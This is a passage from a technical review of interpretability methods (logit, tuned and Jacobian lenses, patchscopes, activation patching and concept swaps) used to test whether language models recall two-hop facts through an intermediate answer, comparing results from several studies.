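Wang and colleagues explain the switch by how much the model has to store on each route. To memorise a data set like this one, it must store about 313,600 items, made up of 40,000 facts and 273,600 combinations. The compositional route requires at most 80,000, because the model stores each fact no more than twice, once in the lower layers for the first hop and once in the upper layers for the second. The model finds the memorised solution first, and weight decay then slowly favours the compositional one because it requires less storage. Consistent with this explanation, stronger weight decay made the switch come sooner.

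If this account is right, the ratio of combinations to single facts should also matter, because each extra combination adds to what the model must store when it memorises but barely changes what the other route requires. With 18 training combinations for every group A fact, the model reached 96.7% on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training data. Increasing the number of entities while keeping the ratio fixed did not change the relative speed.

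This might also explain the tasks in Khandelwal and Pavlick's study, but nobody has tested it in a large model. Ordinary text might contain too few combinations of one kind, such as films with their directors' birth years, for the model to learn a compositional route, so it memorises the few that recur. The small models also saw the same data hundreds of times or more, while developers usually train large models with far less repetition.

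The two training studies differ on whether the lens shows the intermediate entity in a model that has only memorised its training questions. Wang and colleagues examined 300 training questions and found that the entity already ranked highly at layer 5 when the model had just finished memorising. Replacing the vector with one from a different question rarely changed the answer at that stage, and the vector's influence became strong only later. Zhang and colleagues did not see a clear intermediate entity in their memorising model, but they plotted probabilities, whereas Wang and colleagues plotted reciprocal ranks. A token can rank first with a low probability, so the two findings may be compatible. If so, Wang and colleagues' early model would have received a high intermediate score and counted as compositional, although it was probably still answering from memory.

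## How the lens misses or misreads, and what other decoders add

The training experiments showed that an intermediate answer can rank highly in the logit lens even when the model is probably still answering from memory. The lens can also miss an intermediate answer that the model computes and uses, and show something else instead. Such misses matter more for the central study, because its evidence for the direct route consists of readouts in which no intermediate answer appeared.

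### How a computed answer can stay hidden

The logit lens assumes that middle layers represent words in the same coordinates as the last layer. Belrose and colleagues found that this is only partly true. For each layer of Pythia 12B, an open model, they measured which dimensions of the residual stream vary together. These patterns differed more the further apart two layers were, and the last layer's pattern often differed sharply from those before it. The researchers call this representational drift.

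If a middle layer represents France in a direction that happens to match the unembedding row for a comma, the lens will rank the comma first, even though later layers can still use the representation of France.

How badly the lens misreads depends on the model. In Belrose and colleagues' example from GPT-Neo 2.7B, the lens gives no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. When the researchers averaged the lens's probabilities over many texts and compared them with the model's real output, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers of GPT-Neo. A gap of 4 bits means that the lens gives tokens with high probability in the model's output about a sixteenth of that probability, on a geometric average. Llama 3 3B can't be affected as badly, since English antonyms are readable in its middle layers,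 but other kinds of words might drift more.

A concept may also have no token of its own. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced the Jacobian lens, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found that "prompt injection" appears in their readouts as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to notice that the two belong together. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* makes a similar point about numbers. Many models split numbers into single digits, but a model that has worked out twenty-two probably represents it as one quantity, which neither digit describes.

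The review also suggests that an intermediate answer could be stored in a private format. Many parts of a model use a concept like basketball, so it makes sense for them to share one representation. But if only one circuit reads what another writes, their format doesn't have to work for the rest of the model. A decoder that relies on the vocabulary would be unlikely to find such a representation.

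### Could this explain the missing directors?

These problems are more likely to affect the film task than the antonym task. Khandelwal and Pavlick look for "authentic" by its own token, but for Martin Scorsese by the token "Martin". A first name is a poor label for a person because the model needs it mainly when it is about to write the full name, which it never does in this task. When applied to a representation of Scorsese, the lens might rank his surname, or the titles of his other films, well above "Martin". Geva and colleagues' readout for "Iron Man" included "Stark", the hero's surname.

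So the contrast between the two tasks could come partly from the labels. The same problem affects the book task, where the intermediate answers are authors. It affects countries much less, because most have short names that identify them.

Ni and Zou use a better label. They take the first token of every content word in a name, leaving out words like "University" and "Republic", and keep the best rank. In an invented example, "Martin" never rises above 400th place for *Cape Fear*, but the first token of "Scorsese" reaches sixth. The intermediate score would be 0.0025 with the first-name label and 0.17 with Ni and Zou's. The second score isn't high, but a reader would no longer conclude from it that the director is absent. With more labels, one is more likely to rank high by chance, so the control should be a director whose name has the same number of words.

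It would also help to test the label on a task where the model certainly needs the director, such as naming the director of a given film. A researcher would check for "Martin" at the tokens of the title, because it will appear at the last position in the upper layers anyway, where the model is about to write it. If the label fails at the title tokens even in this task, a low score there in the birth-year task is weak evidence about whether the model identifies the director first.

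One reason not to dismiss the original result is that a single good readout of "Martin" is enough for a high intermediate score, yet Khandelwal and Pavlick found almost none across the film task. A poor label could explain this only if it failed nearly every time, which could result from a systematic mismatch but not from occasional bad luck.

### How an unused answer can appear

The lens can give a false reading when unembedding rows overlap, as those of "France" and "Paris" do in the toy example, or when the model recalls a fact that isn't needed for the answer.

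*A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* describes a less obvious case, using the sentence "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". The model might associate champagne with a general quality of Frenchness, separately work out that it needs a capital, and combine the two to get "Paris". Frenchness would also raise the score of "France", even though the model wouldn't have looked up a country and then its capital. A readout alone couldn't rule this out, but the reviewer thinks it is unlikely for most such questions, mainly because of intervention results.

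A token's logit also depends on the length of its unembedding row, because the logit is the product of that length, the state's length and the cosine of the angle between the row and the state. If the row for "authentic" is 20% longer than the row for "auténtico" and the state makes the same angle with both, the English word's logit is 20% higher, provided the logits are positive. The review raises this as a possible reason why English words appear when models process other languages. It would apply equally to Khandelwal and Pavlick's antonym tasks, where the intermediate answer is in English and the final one isn't. A control with unrelated English words would show how large the effect is.

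### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues built the tuned lens in 2023 to deal with drift. It applies a learned transformation before the usual decoding:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h) = W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h + b_\ell)$$

Each layer has its own matrix $A_\ell$, which can rotate and stretch the vector into the last layer's coordinates, and its own constant vector $b_\ell$, which corrects for what the remaining layers add on average. Together they form an affine map. The language model stays frozen while the researchers train these maps to minimise

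$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{final}} \,\|\, p_\ell)\big]$$

Here $p_{\text{final}}$ is the model's actual output distribution, $p_\ell$ is the distribution the lens gives at layer $\ell$, and the KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Training took 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each.

The tuned lens worked well by this standard. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, it gave plausible predictions at layers where the logit lens gave none, and its bias was much lower. In BLOOM 560M, it also predicted the next token substantially better, with or without the model's last layer. Belrose and colleagues found the same improvement across the Pythia models, up to 12 billion parameters. A map trained for one layer usually worked on nearby layers too, but less well where the activations had drifted further. This supports their explanation of why the logit lens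 fails.

For two-hop recall, however, the training target is a problem because it favors predicting the model's final output over showing what the current layer represents. Suppose the model will finally give "Paris" 90% and "France" 1%, while the current layer mainly represents France. A lens that reflects the current layer, with 90% for "France" and 1% for "Paris", has a loss of about 5.8 bits if the other tokens match. A lens that gives the model's final probabilities has a loss of zero.

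*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* makes this objection to any map fitted from middle layers to the last one. If the middle layers currently represent basketball, the map's output includes whatever the later layers usually compute from basketball. The researcher therefore gets a prediction of later computation rather than the current contents of the stream.

Gurnee and colleagues observed this on a two-hop prompt with the answer "red" and the intermediate answer "Mars". The tuned lens had "red" as its top token from layer 38 onward, and "Mars" appeared at some layers but ranked lower. The logit lens showed "Mars" and then "red", though only from about layer 58. A researcher who looked only at top tokens would call this run direct using the tuned lens and compositional using the logit lens.

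They also found that removing the constant $b_\ell$ made the tuned lens's readouts in early layers almost the same as the logit lens's. The constant is the same for every input, so the tuned lens's better predictions at those layers came from how common each token is rather than from the activation.

### The token-identity patchscope

A patchscope uses the model itself as the decoder. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024) presents the general method and describes each variant by the prompt, position, model and layer a vector is taken from and the ones it is inserted into. The logit lens is a special case in which the vector goes straight into the last layer, so only the unembedding is left to apply.

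For the token-identity version, the researcher takes these steps:

1. Run the model on the two-hop question and save the vector at the layer and position of interest.
2. Run the model on a second prompt in which random tokens each occur twice, such as "cup cup; seven seven; road road;", followed by a placeholder.
3. Replace the vector at the placeholder with the saved one, at the same layer.
4. Let the remaining layers run and read the logits.

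The second prompt leads the model to repeat whatever is in the last position. If the saved vector represents France in a form the later layers can use, the model should output "France", even if the unembedding matrix can't decode the vector directly. This avoids the problem of drift without training anything.

But the later layers can also do more than translate. A vector from the last position of a two-hop question may contain both the country and the request for a capital, and the remaining layers might combine these into "Paris" before the researcher reads the result. Khandelwal and Pavlick point out that the method was designed to decode the model's next-token prediction better than the logit lens does, and that their purpose is slightly different.

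They still repeated their analysis with this method. In tasks with compositional signatures, the intermediate answer again rose before the final one or together with it. When the two rise together, the evidence for an order is weaker than when one clearly leads, although the two curves can come from different token positions. The method also uses the same first-token labels, so it has the same problem with "Martin".

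The link to embedding geometry was weaker with the patchscope, with an $r^2$ of 0.30 instead of 0.65 for a shift and 0.34 instead of 0.52 for a linear map. With 12 tasks, an $r^2$ of 0.30 would occur by chance about one time in 15. Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that the logit lens's coordinates may suit intermediate answers better. The original correlation may also have been too high. The logit lens and the measure of fit both depend on unembedding rows, so an oddity in those rows could affect both, while the patchscope is less directly tied to them. Nobody has tested which explanation is right.

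### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens also corrects the coordinates of a middle layer, but it doesn't try to predict the output. It measures what happens to later states when the activation changes slightly. For each layer, Gurnee and colleagues calculate the matrix

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t' \ge t,\,\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The derivative inside the brackets, called a Jacobian, describes how a small change in the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ shifts the final-layer vector at position $t'$, which can be the same position or any later one. They average it over positions and over 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens each, then decode with

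$$\text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens.

The average over contexts separates a concept from what the model does with it on one occasion. Suppose a researcher pushes an activation slightly towards France and measures how much this raises the scores of three words:

| Context | France | Paris | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text asks for a capital | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
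| The text asks for a language | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| The text is about to name the country | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| The text tells a travel story | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

The numbers in this example are invented. With only the first context, the lens would read the activation as "Paris", the same mistake the tuned lens makes. With the average, it would read "France". According to *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a small push also helps because it's too weak to set off the further computation that a strong representation of France would cause. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) explains mathematically why such an average can come close to the best possible readout, and how nonlinear effects make it less accurate.

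The Jacobian lens averages over later positions, so it gives weight to any word that the vector makes more likely later in the text, even if the model is unlikely to say it next. At "Tower" in the Eiffel Tower sentence, the next word is "stands", so a decoder that reflects only the next token is unlikely to show "France".

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) shows how much the benefit can vary. The study asked three models to think of a sport without naming it. In the middle layers of one model, the Jacobian lens gave the unnamed sport a probability of 0.54, while the logit lens gave fragments of punctuation at about 0.001. In another model, Huginn-0125, the logit lens already showed the right word weakly at every layer, and the Jacobian lens only made it stand out more. These readouts were chosen as typical illustrations and are not averages.

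### How the three lenses compare

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate answers, including two-hop questions, arithmetic and rhymes. Each intermediate was a single-token word that appeared neither in the prompt nor as the predicted output. The researchers decoded one position per prompt and counted an intermediate as recovered if it was among the top $k$ tokens at any layer. They summarised the results over a range of $k$, so a lens that always ranked the intermediate first would score 1.

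The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets, and the tuned lens did worst overall. The tuned lens recovered almost nothing on the two sets where the next token was only a full stop or a line break. The Jacobian lens's lead over the logit lens was modest on two-hop questions and larger on multilingual prompts, rhymes, misspelled words and arithmetic with several operations.

Much of the Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens comes from working at earlier layers. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, none of the three lenses gave meaningful readouts in the first third of the network. From about layer 38 to layer 58, the Jacobian lens began to recover intermediates that the logit lens mostly missed. After that, the logit lens performed about as well, and in the last few layers all three showed the next token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, gives 38 to 92% of the network's depth as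 the useful range for the Jacobian lens in this model. If an intermediate answer is still present in the upper part of this range, a score that takes the best layer will hardly differ between the two lenses. The choice of lens will matter more for a study of when the answer first forms.

The comparison used only single-token intermediates, so it doesn't show how the lenses would do with a multi-token name like Martin Scorsese. It measured how often each lens found the right intermediate, but not how often it showed a plausible wrong one. The team that invented the Jacobian lens also designed the test, although the reviewer reports replicating the paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B.

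It is also unclear which part of the method produces the advantage. Gurnee and colleagues tried versions that measure the effect on the current position, on later positions, or on both, and describe the results as fairly consistent. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* concludes from the same results that versions limited to the current position only mildly beat the logit lens, and that the rest of the gain comes from including later positions. It adds that Gurnee and colleagues still found the current-position versions more useful than the logit lens in earlier layers, which a score over all layers might not capture.

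An informal independent test on two small GPT-2 models had the opposite result, with the logit lens ahead at all 11 layers tested in one model and 22 of 23 in the other. However, that test measured how well each lens recovered the model's next token rather than intermediate answers. Gurnee and colleagues also report that their lens predicts the next token worse than the logit lens through most of the network, and they take this as a sign that it serves a different purpose. The Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting the five tokens after the next one, which is harder to reconcile with the reason for averaging over later positions. GPT-2 is a favourable case for the logit lens. The test is a reason to check the Jacobian lens on each small model before relying on it, but it doesn't contradict the main comparison.

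The choice of target layer is unsettled too. The formula above and the pseudocode from Gurnee and colleagues both use the final layer. But for Claude Sonnet 4.5 they stopped one layer earlier, because the final layer sometimes added noisy tokens to the readouts. They suspect that this layer mostly adjusts next-token predictions and contains less of the meaning. Stopping earlier recovered slightly more intermediates. A researcher who uses the final layer may get somewhat noisier readouts than those in the paper, and it's uncertain which layer is better for other models.

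Other researchers have changed how they calculate the derivative. *U-Space* (2026) compares the Jacobian lens with the R-lens of Blank and colleagues, which uses the same data and differs only in that calculation.

None of these changes solves the problem of names with several tokens. For that, Gurnee and colleagues propose a "template lens". They asked Claude to write passages that end just before a given word would appear, and averaged the model's activations at the end of these passages. If $\mu_w$ is this average for the word $w$, $\mu$ the average over all words and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the activations, the direction for $w$ is

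$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

The small number $\lambda$ keeps the calculation stable. This direction separates passages where the model is about to output the word from those where it is about to output something else. In principle, the same method could give a single direction for the whole name "Martin Scorsese". Gurnee and colleagues call the method a proof of concept and warn that it shares some of the tuned lens's faults.

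### What counts as finding the answer

Studies differ in more than their thresholds:

| Study | Decoder | Label | Where it looks | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khandelwal and Pavlick | logit lens | first token | every query position, every layer | best reciprocal rank, high from 0.5 |
| Ni and Zou | logit and Jacobian lens | first token of each content word | last prompt token, layers fixed in advance | top 100, minus a control |
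| *Making LLMs Say What They Think* | linear probe or tuned lens | first token | two positions, any layer | top 100 |
| Gurnee and colleagues | all three lenses | a word with one token | one position, any layer | top $k$, for many values of $k$ |

*Making LLMs Say What They Think* shows how much can depend on the choice of decoder. Its main decoder is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations from one-hop questions to predict the first token of the answer. The researchers apply it to two-hop questions at the subject's last token, both in the question and in the first step of the model's written reasoning. Because the second position is in text the model has generated, the study doesn't measure recall in a single forward pass.

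In three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, the probe found the right intermediate answer in only 11 to 30% of cases. In 32 to 54%, the model's written reasoning included an intermediate answer that the probe did not find. The researchers take this as a sign that the models reached the answer by a shortcut, but the results would look the same if the probe had missed an intermediate answer that was there. They report that their probes are 83 to 91% accurate on held-out data, which makes misses less likely, but a probe trained on one-hop questions may work less well when the answer is only an intermediate step. The models also got only 20 to 33% of the two-hop questions right, so in many cases they may not have known the first fact.

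The study also scores, from 0 to 1, how well the written reasoning matches what the decoder finds. Replacing the probe with the tuned lens raised this score from 0.47 to 0.51 for Llama 3.1 8B, lowered it from 0.51 to 0.39 for Qwen3 8B, and left it at 0.45 for Gemma 2 9B. Qwen went from the highest score of the three to the lowest, so comparisons between models this close together are not reliable unless they hold for more than one decoder.

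### Choosing a decoder

The logit lens is still a sensible place to start. It needs no training, works on any model with open weights and gives results that can be compared with earlier studies. Gurnee and colleagues propose their own method but still call the logit lens very useful in practice at the layers where it works. On two-hop questions, they found only a modest gain from replacing it.

The Jacobian lens is worth adding when the timing matters, or when the intermediate answer probably forms at an earlier token where it isn't a likely next word. It takes a moderate amount of compute. Ten sequences were enough to beat the other two lenses, but each sequence needs a backward pass for every dimension of the residual stream, or about 31,000 passes in total for a model with 3,072 dimensions. The lens should be made from the same version of the model as the one being studied. Ni and Zou,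 for example, found that the public lens for Gemma came from the base model, so they made a new one for the instruction-tuned version.

The tuned lens is a poor choice for finding intermediate answers and is better suited to measuring how early the final answer becomes predictable. A patchscope is a good second check because it doesn't require the vector to be in the unembedding's coordinates. But if it shows the final answer earlier than the other methods do, researchers should be cautious, because the later layers may have computed that answer during decoding.

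For films and directors, better labels would probably help more than a new decoder. A probe trained to recognise whole people, and tested against directors of other films, would avoid the first-name problem. If it also failed to detect Scorsese at any layer or position, the case for a direct route would be considerably stronger. If it detected a representation of him, the researcher would still have to show that the model used that representation to get the year.

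## How to test whether the model uses the intermediate answer

Even a perfect decoder can only show that the residual stream contains "Martin Scorsese". To find out whether the model uses this intermediate answer to produce "1942", a researcher has to change its representation during the forward pass and see whether the output changes too.

### Why a readable answer can be idle

A model recalls far more than it needs, such as Chicago when the question is about Michael Jordan's sport. An intermediate answer affects the output only if a later attention head or MLP reads it. The logit lens can't test whether one does, because it decodes the vector with the unembedding matrix, while the later layers process that vector with their own weights.

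The earlier toy model shows how two models can give identical readouts and still work differently. After layer 2 its state was (1, 2, 0.5), where the first component represents "tower" and the second "France". Layer 3 then added (−0.5, −1, 2.5), which put "Paris" in the lead. Suppose that in version A, layer 3 gets the 2.5 by multiplying the "France" component by 1.25. In version B, it multiplies the "tower" component by 2.5 instead. Every lens readout is the same in both versions. Now set the "France" component to zero after layer 2 and let layer 3 run:

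| | Version A (reads "France") | Version B (reads "tower") |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of "Paris", normal run | 3 | 3 |
| Logit of "Paris", "France" removed | −0.2 | 1.8 |
| Top token, "France" removed | tower | Paris |

Version A loses the right answer and version B keeps it, so only version A was using "France". But the logit of "Paris" also falls by 1.2 in version B because the rows for "France" and "Paris" overlap, which can also make a lens readout misleading. A researcher who checked only whether the logit of "Paris" fell would wrongly conclude that version B takes the compositional route.

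### How activation patching works

The standard intervention is activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with an activation from another:

1. Run the model on the question of interest and record its answer.
2. Run it on a second question, the donor, and save the vector at a chosen layer and position.
3. Run the first question again, and put the donor's vector in place of the original one.
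4. Let the remaining layers run and compare the new answer with the old one.

The choice of donor determines what a researcher can conclude. Suppose the first question is "What is the capital of the Eiffel Tower's country?" and the donor is "What is the capital of the Great Wall's country?" If patching changes the answer from "Paris" to "Beijing", the donor's vector may have supplied either "China" or the answer "Beijing" itself. A better donor is "What is the language of the Great Wall's country?" Its answer is "Chinese", so if the patched run outputs "Beijing", the vector most likely supplied "China" and the model then looked up the capital.

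A patch that has no effect is harder to interpret, because the model may not use the intermediate answer or may store it at another layer or position.

### A small push towards the intermediate answer

In 2024, Yang and colleagues tested both hops in LLaMA-2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They built a dataset from Wikidata, TwoHopFact, with 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types. They paired each two-hop prompt, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", with a one-hop prompt, in this case "The mother of Stevie Wonder is".

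For the first hop, they apply the logit lens at the last token of the description, here the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'". Their recall score, $\text{recall}_\ell$, is the log probability that the lens assigns at layer $\ell$ to "Stevie", the first token of the intermediate answer.

They then changed the prompt so that it no longer described Stevie Wonder, by naming another song ("the singer of 'Thriller'") or changing the relation ("a plagiarist of 'Superstition'"). If the model identifies the singer, the original prompt should give a higher recall score than the changed one. Otherwise, it should do so only about half the time. Comparing the same token in two similar prompts controls for a general preference for the word "Stevie".

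For the second hop, they measured how similar the model's output is for the two-hop prompt and its one-hop partner. With $p_2$ and $p_1$ for the two output distributions and $H$ for the cross-entropy, which is lower when two distributions agree, the consistency score is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}H(p_2, p_1) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(p_1, p_2)$$

The score doesn't depend on whether the model's answer is correct. A model that is wrong about who Stevie Wonder's mother is can still use Stevie Wonder as the intermediate answer to the two-hop question, and it should then give the same wrong answer to both prompts.

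The intervention moves the vector in the direction that raises the recall score fastest:

$$h_\ell + \alpha \nabla_{h_\ell}\,\text{recall}_\ell$$

The researchers calculated whether consistency starts to rise or fall as $\alpha$ increases from zero. If the model uses Stevie Wonder to find the mother, a stronger representation of him should make the two outputs more alike. A randomly initialised model confirmed that the chance level is 50%. The table gives the share of prompts that passed each test at the best layer:

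| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall is higher than with another song | 71% | 72% | 78% | 50% |
| Recall is higher than with another relation | 63% | 64% | 76% | 50% |
| Raising recall raises consistency | 64% | 65% | 61% | 50% |

The evidence for the second hop is modest. The test measures only the direction of change, so a tiny increase in consistency counts as much as a large one, and the answer itself might never change. The scores also peak late, which weakens the evidence. In the 7B model, recall of the singer, measured by comparison with another song, peaked at the last layer, where the score is just the probability that the model would say "Stevie" next. The consistency test peaked one layer earlier, which leaves only one layer for the model to fetch the singer and look up his mother. The effect was also above chance in the middle layers, but part of the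 peak may come from something simpler than a second lookup.

Yang and colleagues also counted how often a prompt passed both tests. In the 7B model, up to 46% did so when the comparison was with another song, against 25% by chance. But if the two tests were unrelated, one would expect about 0.71 × 0.64, or 45%. Over the whole dataset, then, prompts where the model recalled the singer more strongly seem to have been no more likely to pass the second test. If a distinct group of prompts followed the compositional route, successes on the two tests should have occurred together more often than that. (This is only a rough check, because the peaks come from different layers.)

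Success rates vary widely between types of question. In all three models, the second-hop test succeeded on 82 to 89% of prompts for "president of anthem's country" and 81 to 86% for "founder of person's undergraduate university". Yang and colleagues consider the evidence for the whole route relatively strong if more than 64% of a type's prompts pass both tests, based on an 80% success rate for each (0.8 × 0.8). When the comparison prompt used a different subject, such as another song, 12 of the 52 types met this standard in the 70B model, but only three did in the 13B model. The variation fits Khandelwal and Pavlick's finding that the route depends on the task, although Yang and colleagues' prompts name the steps.

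The researchers describe their results as a possible lower bound because they changed only one layer at a time, at one position, and in a direction chosen for a single token of the singer's name. The test could miss cases where the model recalls the singer elsewhere or uses a different representation of him.

### Patching between tasks that share a first step

Khandelwal and Pavlick replaced whole vectors in Llama 3 3B and looked for specific changes in the output. They paired tasks with the same first step $f$ but different second steps, $g$ and $g'$. For example, two of their tasks involve finding the antonym of an English word and then translating it, into Spanish in one task and German in the other.

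Suppose the model is answering the Spanish question for "bogus", and the donor is a German question about "philosophical". The patched run could then move towards or away from four answers:

| Answer | Example | Source of the antonym | Language | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $g(f(x))$ | auténtico | original run | Spanish | −0.95 |
| $g(f(x'))$ | práctico | donor | Spanish | +0.20 |
| $g'(f(x))$ | authentisch | original run | German | −0.40 |
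| $g'(f(x'))$ | praktisch | donor | German | +0.24 |

The effects are averages over many pairs of words in the antonym tasks.

The rise of "práctico" is the most informative result because neither question has this word as its answer, so the model can't simply have copied it. The natural explanation is that the donor's vector supplied "practical" and the original run translated it into Spanish. The fall of "auténtico" is much weaker evidence, because almost any vector from another run could disrupt the calculation. The rise of "praktisch" means that the donor's vector contained more than the antonym. Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that it also held either the German answer or a function vector, a representation of the task that can make a model perform that task in another context.

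The text gives no unit for these "causal effects on predicted values", so their size is hard to judge. They are unlikely to be plain changes in probability, because "auténtico" and "authentisch" fall by 1.35 in total, and the probabilities of two different tokens can't add up to more than 1. (The sum would be possible if the Spanish and German words often shared a first token, since the same fall would then count twice.) Changes in reciprocal rank would fit the numbers and the study's other measurements. If so, the original answer drops from first place to an average reciprocal rank of at most 0.05, equivalent to 20th place. The rise of 0.20 could mean that "práctico" comes first in one case out of five, or fifth in every case. Either way, the patch suppresses the old answer much more reliably than it produces the new one.

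Khandelwal and Pavlick took each donor vector from the layer and position where its intermediate answer ranked highest, and used only donors where that answer's reciprocal rank was at least 0.5. They always inserted the vector at layer 18 of 28, at the 71st percentile of the query's positions, or roughly the fifth token in a seven-token query. This is the median location of the intermediate answer's peak reciprocal rank in runs where it reached 0.5.

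The researchers compared two groups of patched questions. In the compositional group, the intermediate score was at least 0.5. In the direct group, it was at most 0.2, so the intermediate answer never ranked above fifth. The patch had clearly different effects in the two groups. For the two tasks that start by finding a product's company, the effects were smaller than for antonyms, but larger in the compositional group than in the direct group. Comparing the groups in this way holds the task constant, so differences between antonyms and companies can't explain the result.

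If the model takes the direct route in the direct group, the patch should have a weak effect there. But a weak effect can't establish that these runs have no intermediate answer, because the patch targets the place where the model typically stores it in compositional runs. If the model stored the intermediate answer at an earlier token in a direct-looking run, or had already used it by layer 18, the patch would miss it. The donor's vector may also be in a form that the model doesn't use in these runs.

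The result counts against the possibility that the direct-looking runs kept an intermediate answer at the usual place, but in a form the lens can't decode. A patch replaces the whole vector, including any parts the lens can't decode, so it should have changed the answer in these runs too. To test the remaining possibilities, researchers could repeat the patch at every layer and position and map where it changes the answer.

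There was no sign of a shared intermediate answer in the arithmetic tasks. Adding 10 and doubling shares a first step with adding 100 and doubling if the model doubles first and then adds 20 or 200. But patching a vector from one task into the other mainly made the original answer less likely and the donor's final answer more likely. Khandelwal and Pavlick note that the donor's vector may have contained only that final answer.

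The design also can't test the clearest example of the direct route, because it needs two tasks with the same first step and no other task in the study starts by finding a film's director. No other task starts by finding a book's author either. So the patching results support the compositional reading of antonyms but provide no evidence about the missing directors.

### Swapping one concept for another

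Because a patch replaces the whole vector, a researcher can't be sure which part of it changed the answer. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues change the vector along only two directions. The Jacobian lens gives each word a direction in the residual stream, and they swap the vector's components along two of these directions.

If $V$ is a matrix whose two columns are the directions for "spider" and "ant", the coordinates of the activation $h$ are $c = V^{+}h$, where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. The new activation is

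$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

where $\sigma$ exchanges the two coordinates. If the two directions are the first two axes of a three-dimensional space, an activation of (3, 0.5, 7) becomes (0.5, 3, 7). The 7, which could stand for the request to count legs, stays the same. When the directions overlap, the pseudoinverse separates their contributions.

With the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally answers 8. When the researchers replaced the model's internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant" at every position, it answered 6. Neither animal appears in the prompt or the answer, so the model seems to have used the new animal to recall the number of legs.

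Another example resembles Khandelwal and Pavlick's antonym tasks. Asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the model gives the Chinese word for "big", and the Jacobian lens shows the English words "big" and "bigger" in the intermediate layers. Swapping these for "long" and "longer" changes the answer to the Chinese word for "long". Larger norms in the unembedding rows for English words would not explain this change, though they might explain why English words appear in a readout.

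Gurnee and colleagues repeated the test on 50 two-hop prompts, each time choosing the new intermediate answer at random from the same category. They counted a swap as successful only if the corresponding new answer became the model's top prediction:

| Model | Successful swaps |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70% |

This is much stronger evidence than a rise in consistency, because a swap that only damaged the calculation would almost never produce the right number of legs for an ant. With only 50 prompts, though, the difference between Haiku and the larger models could be due to chance.

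A failed swap doesn't necessarily mean that the model took a direct route. In a related experiment, the researchers swapped countries, months, animals and number words that were named in one-hop prompts. The same swap of France for China correctly changed the capital, the language and the continent, so different lookups can use the same representation of a country. Success ranged from 42 of 48 swaps for countries to none of 48 for number words. Across all four categories, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, and doubling the strength raised this to 101. Swaps failed mostly where the original word's direction was only weakly present. Either the model computes with small numbers some other way, or the lens's directions for them don't match the ones the model uses.

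The choice of lens matters more for these interventions than for reading intermediate answers, where the Jacobian lens did only modestly better than the logit lens on two-hop questions. Removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate answer changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the logit lens's direction, and swaps along Jacobian-lens directions succeeded substantially more often in all three Claude models. A failed swap with logit-lens directions is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the intermediate answer.

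### Does the swap secretly change the answer?

In the toy model, removing "France" also lowered "Paris" because their directions overlap. Similarly, if the direction for "spider" contains a little of "8" and the direction for "ant" a little of "6", the swap could change the answer directly, without the model looking up the number of legs.

Swapping the intermediate answer might work only because the swap also changes a hidden component of the final answer. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues compared intermediate swaps with swaps of the final answer, such as "8" for "6", over different ranges of layers. If the hidden component explained the effect, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swap took effect earlier by a median of about 17% of the network's depth, as expected if the model first forms "spider" and later uses it to find "8". The comparison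 includes only trials where the swap succeeded, and a median can't rule out a hidden answer component in individual prompts.

The researchers also tested whether the readable part of the representation is the part the model uses. They built a second representation of each intermediate answer without using the lens. For China, for example, they averaged the activations over prompts that imply China in different ways and ask different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all the intermediate answers. They split the result into the part that a combination of 25 lens directions could reproduce and the remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 10 to 15% of the variance.

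They then swapped intermediate answers in 90 two-hop prompts, using one part at a time:

| What the researchers swapped | New answer ranked first |
|---|---|
| single-word lens directions | 60% |
| lens part of the averaged representation | 61% |
| remaining part | 28% |
| remaining part, with the lens part held at its original value | 6% |

The remaining part had some effect, but most of it disappeared when the researchers held the lens part fixed. Later layers had apparently used the remaining part to rebuild the lens part, which then changed the answer. So the part the lens can read accounts for most of the effect on the answer, even though the lens can't read most of the representation. This makes it less likely that this model does the real computation for two-hop questions in a format the lens can't read. The result doesn't show whether the same is true in Llama 3 3B, or for intermediate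 answers that the model can't name with a single token.

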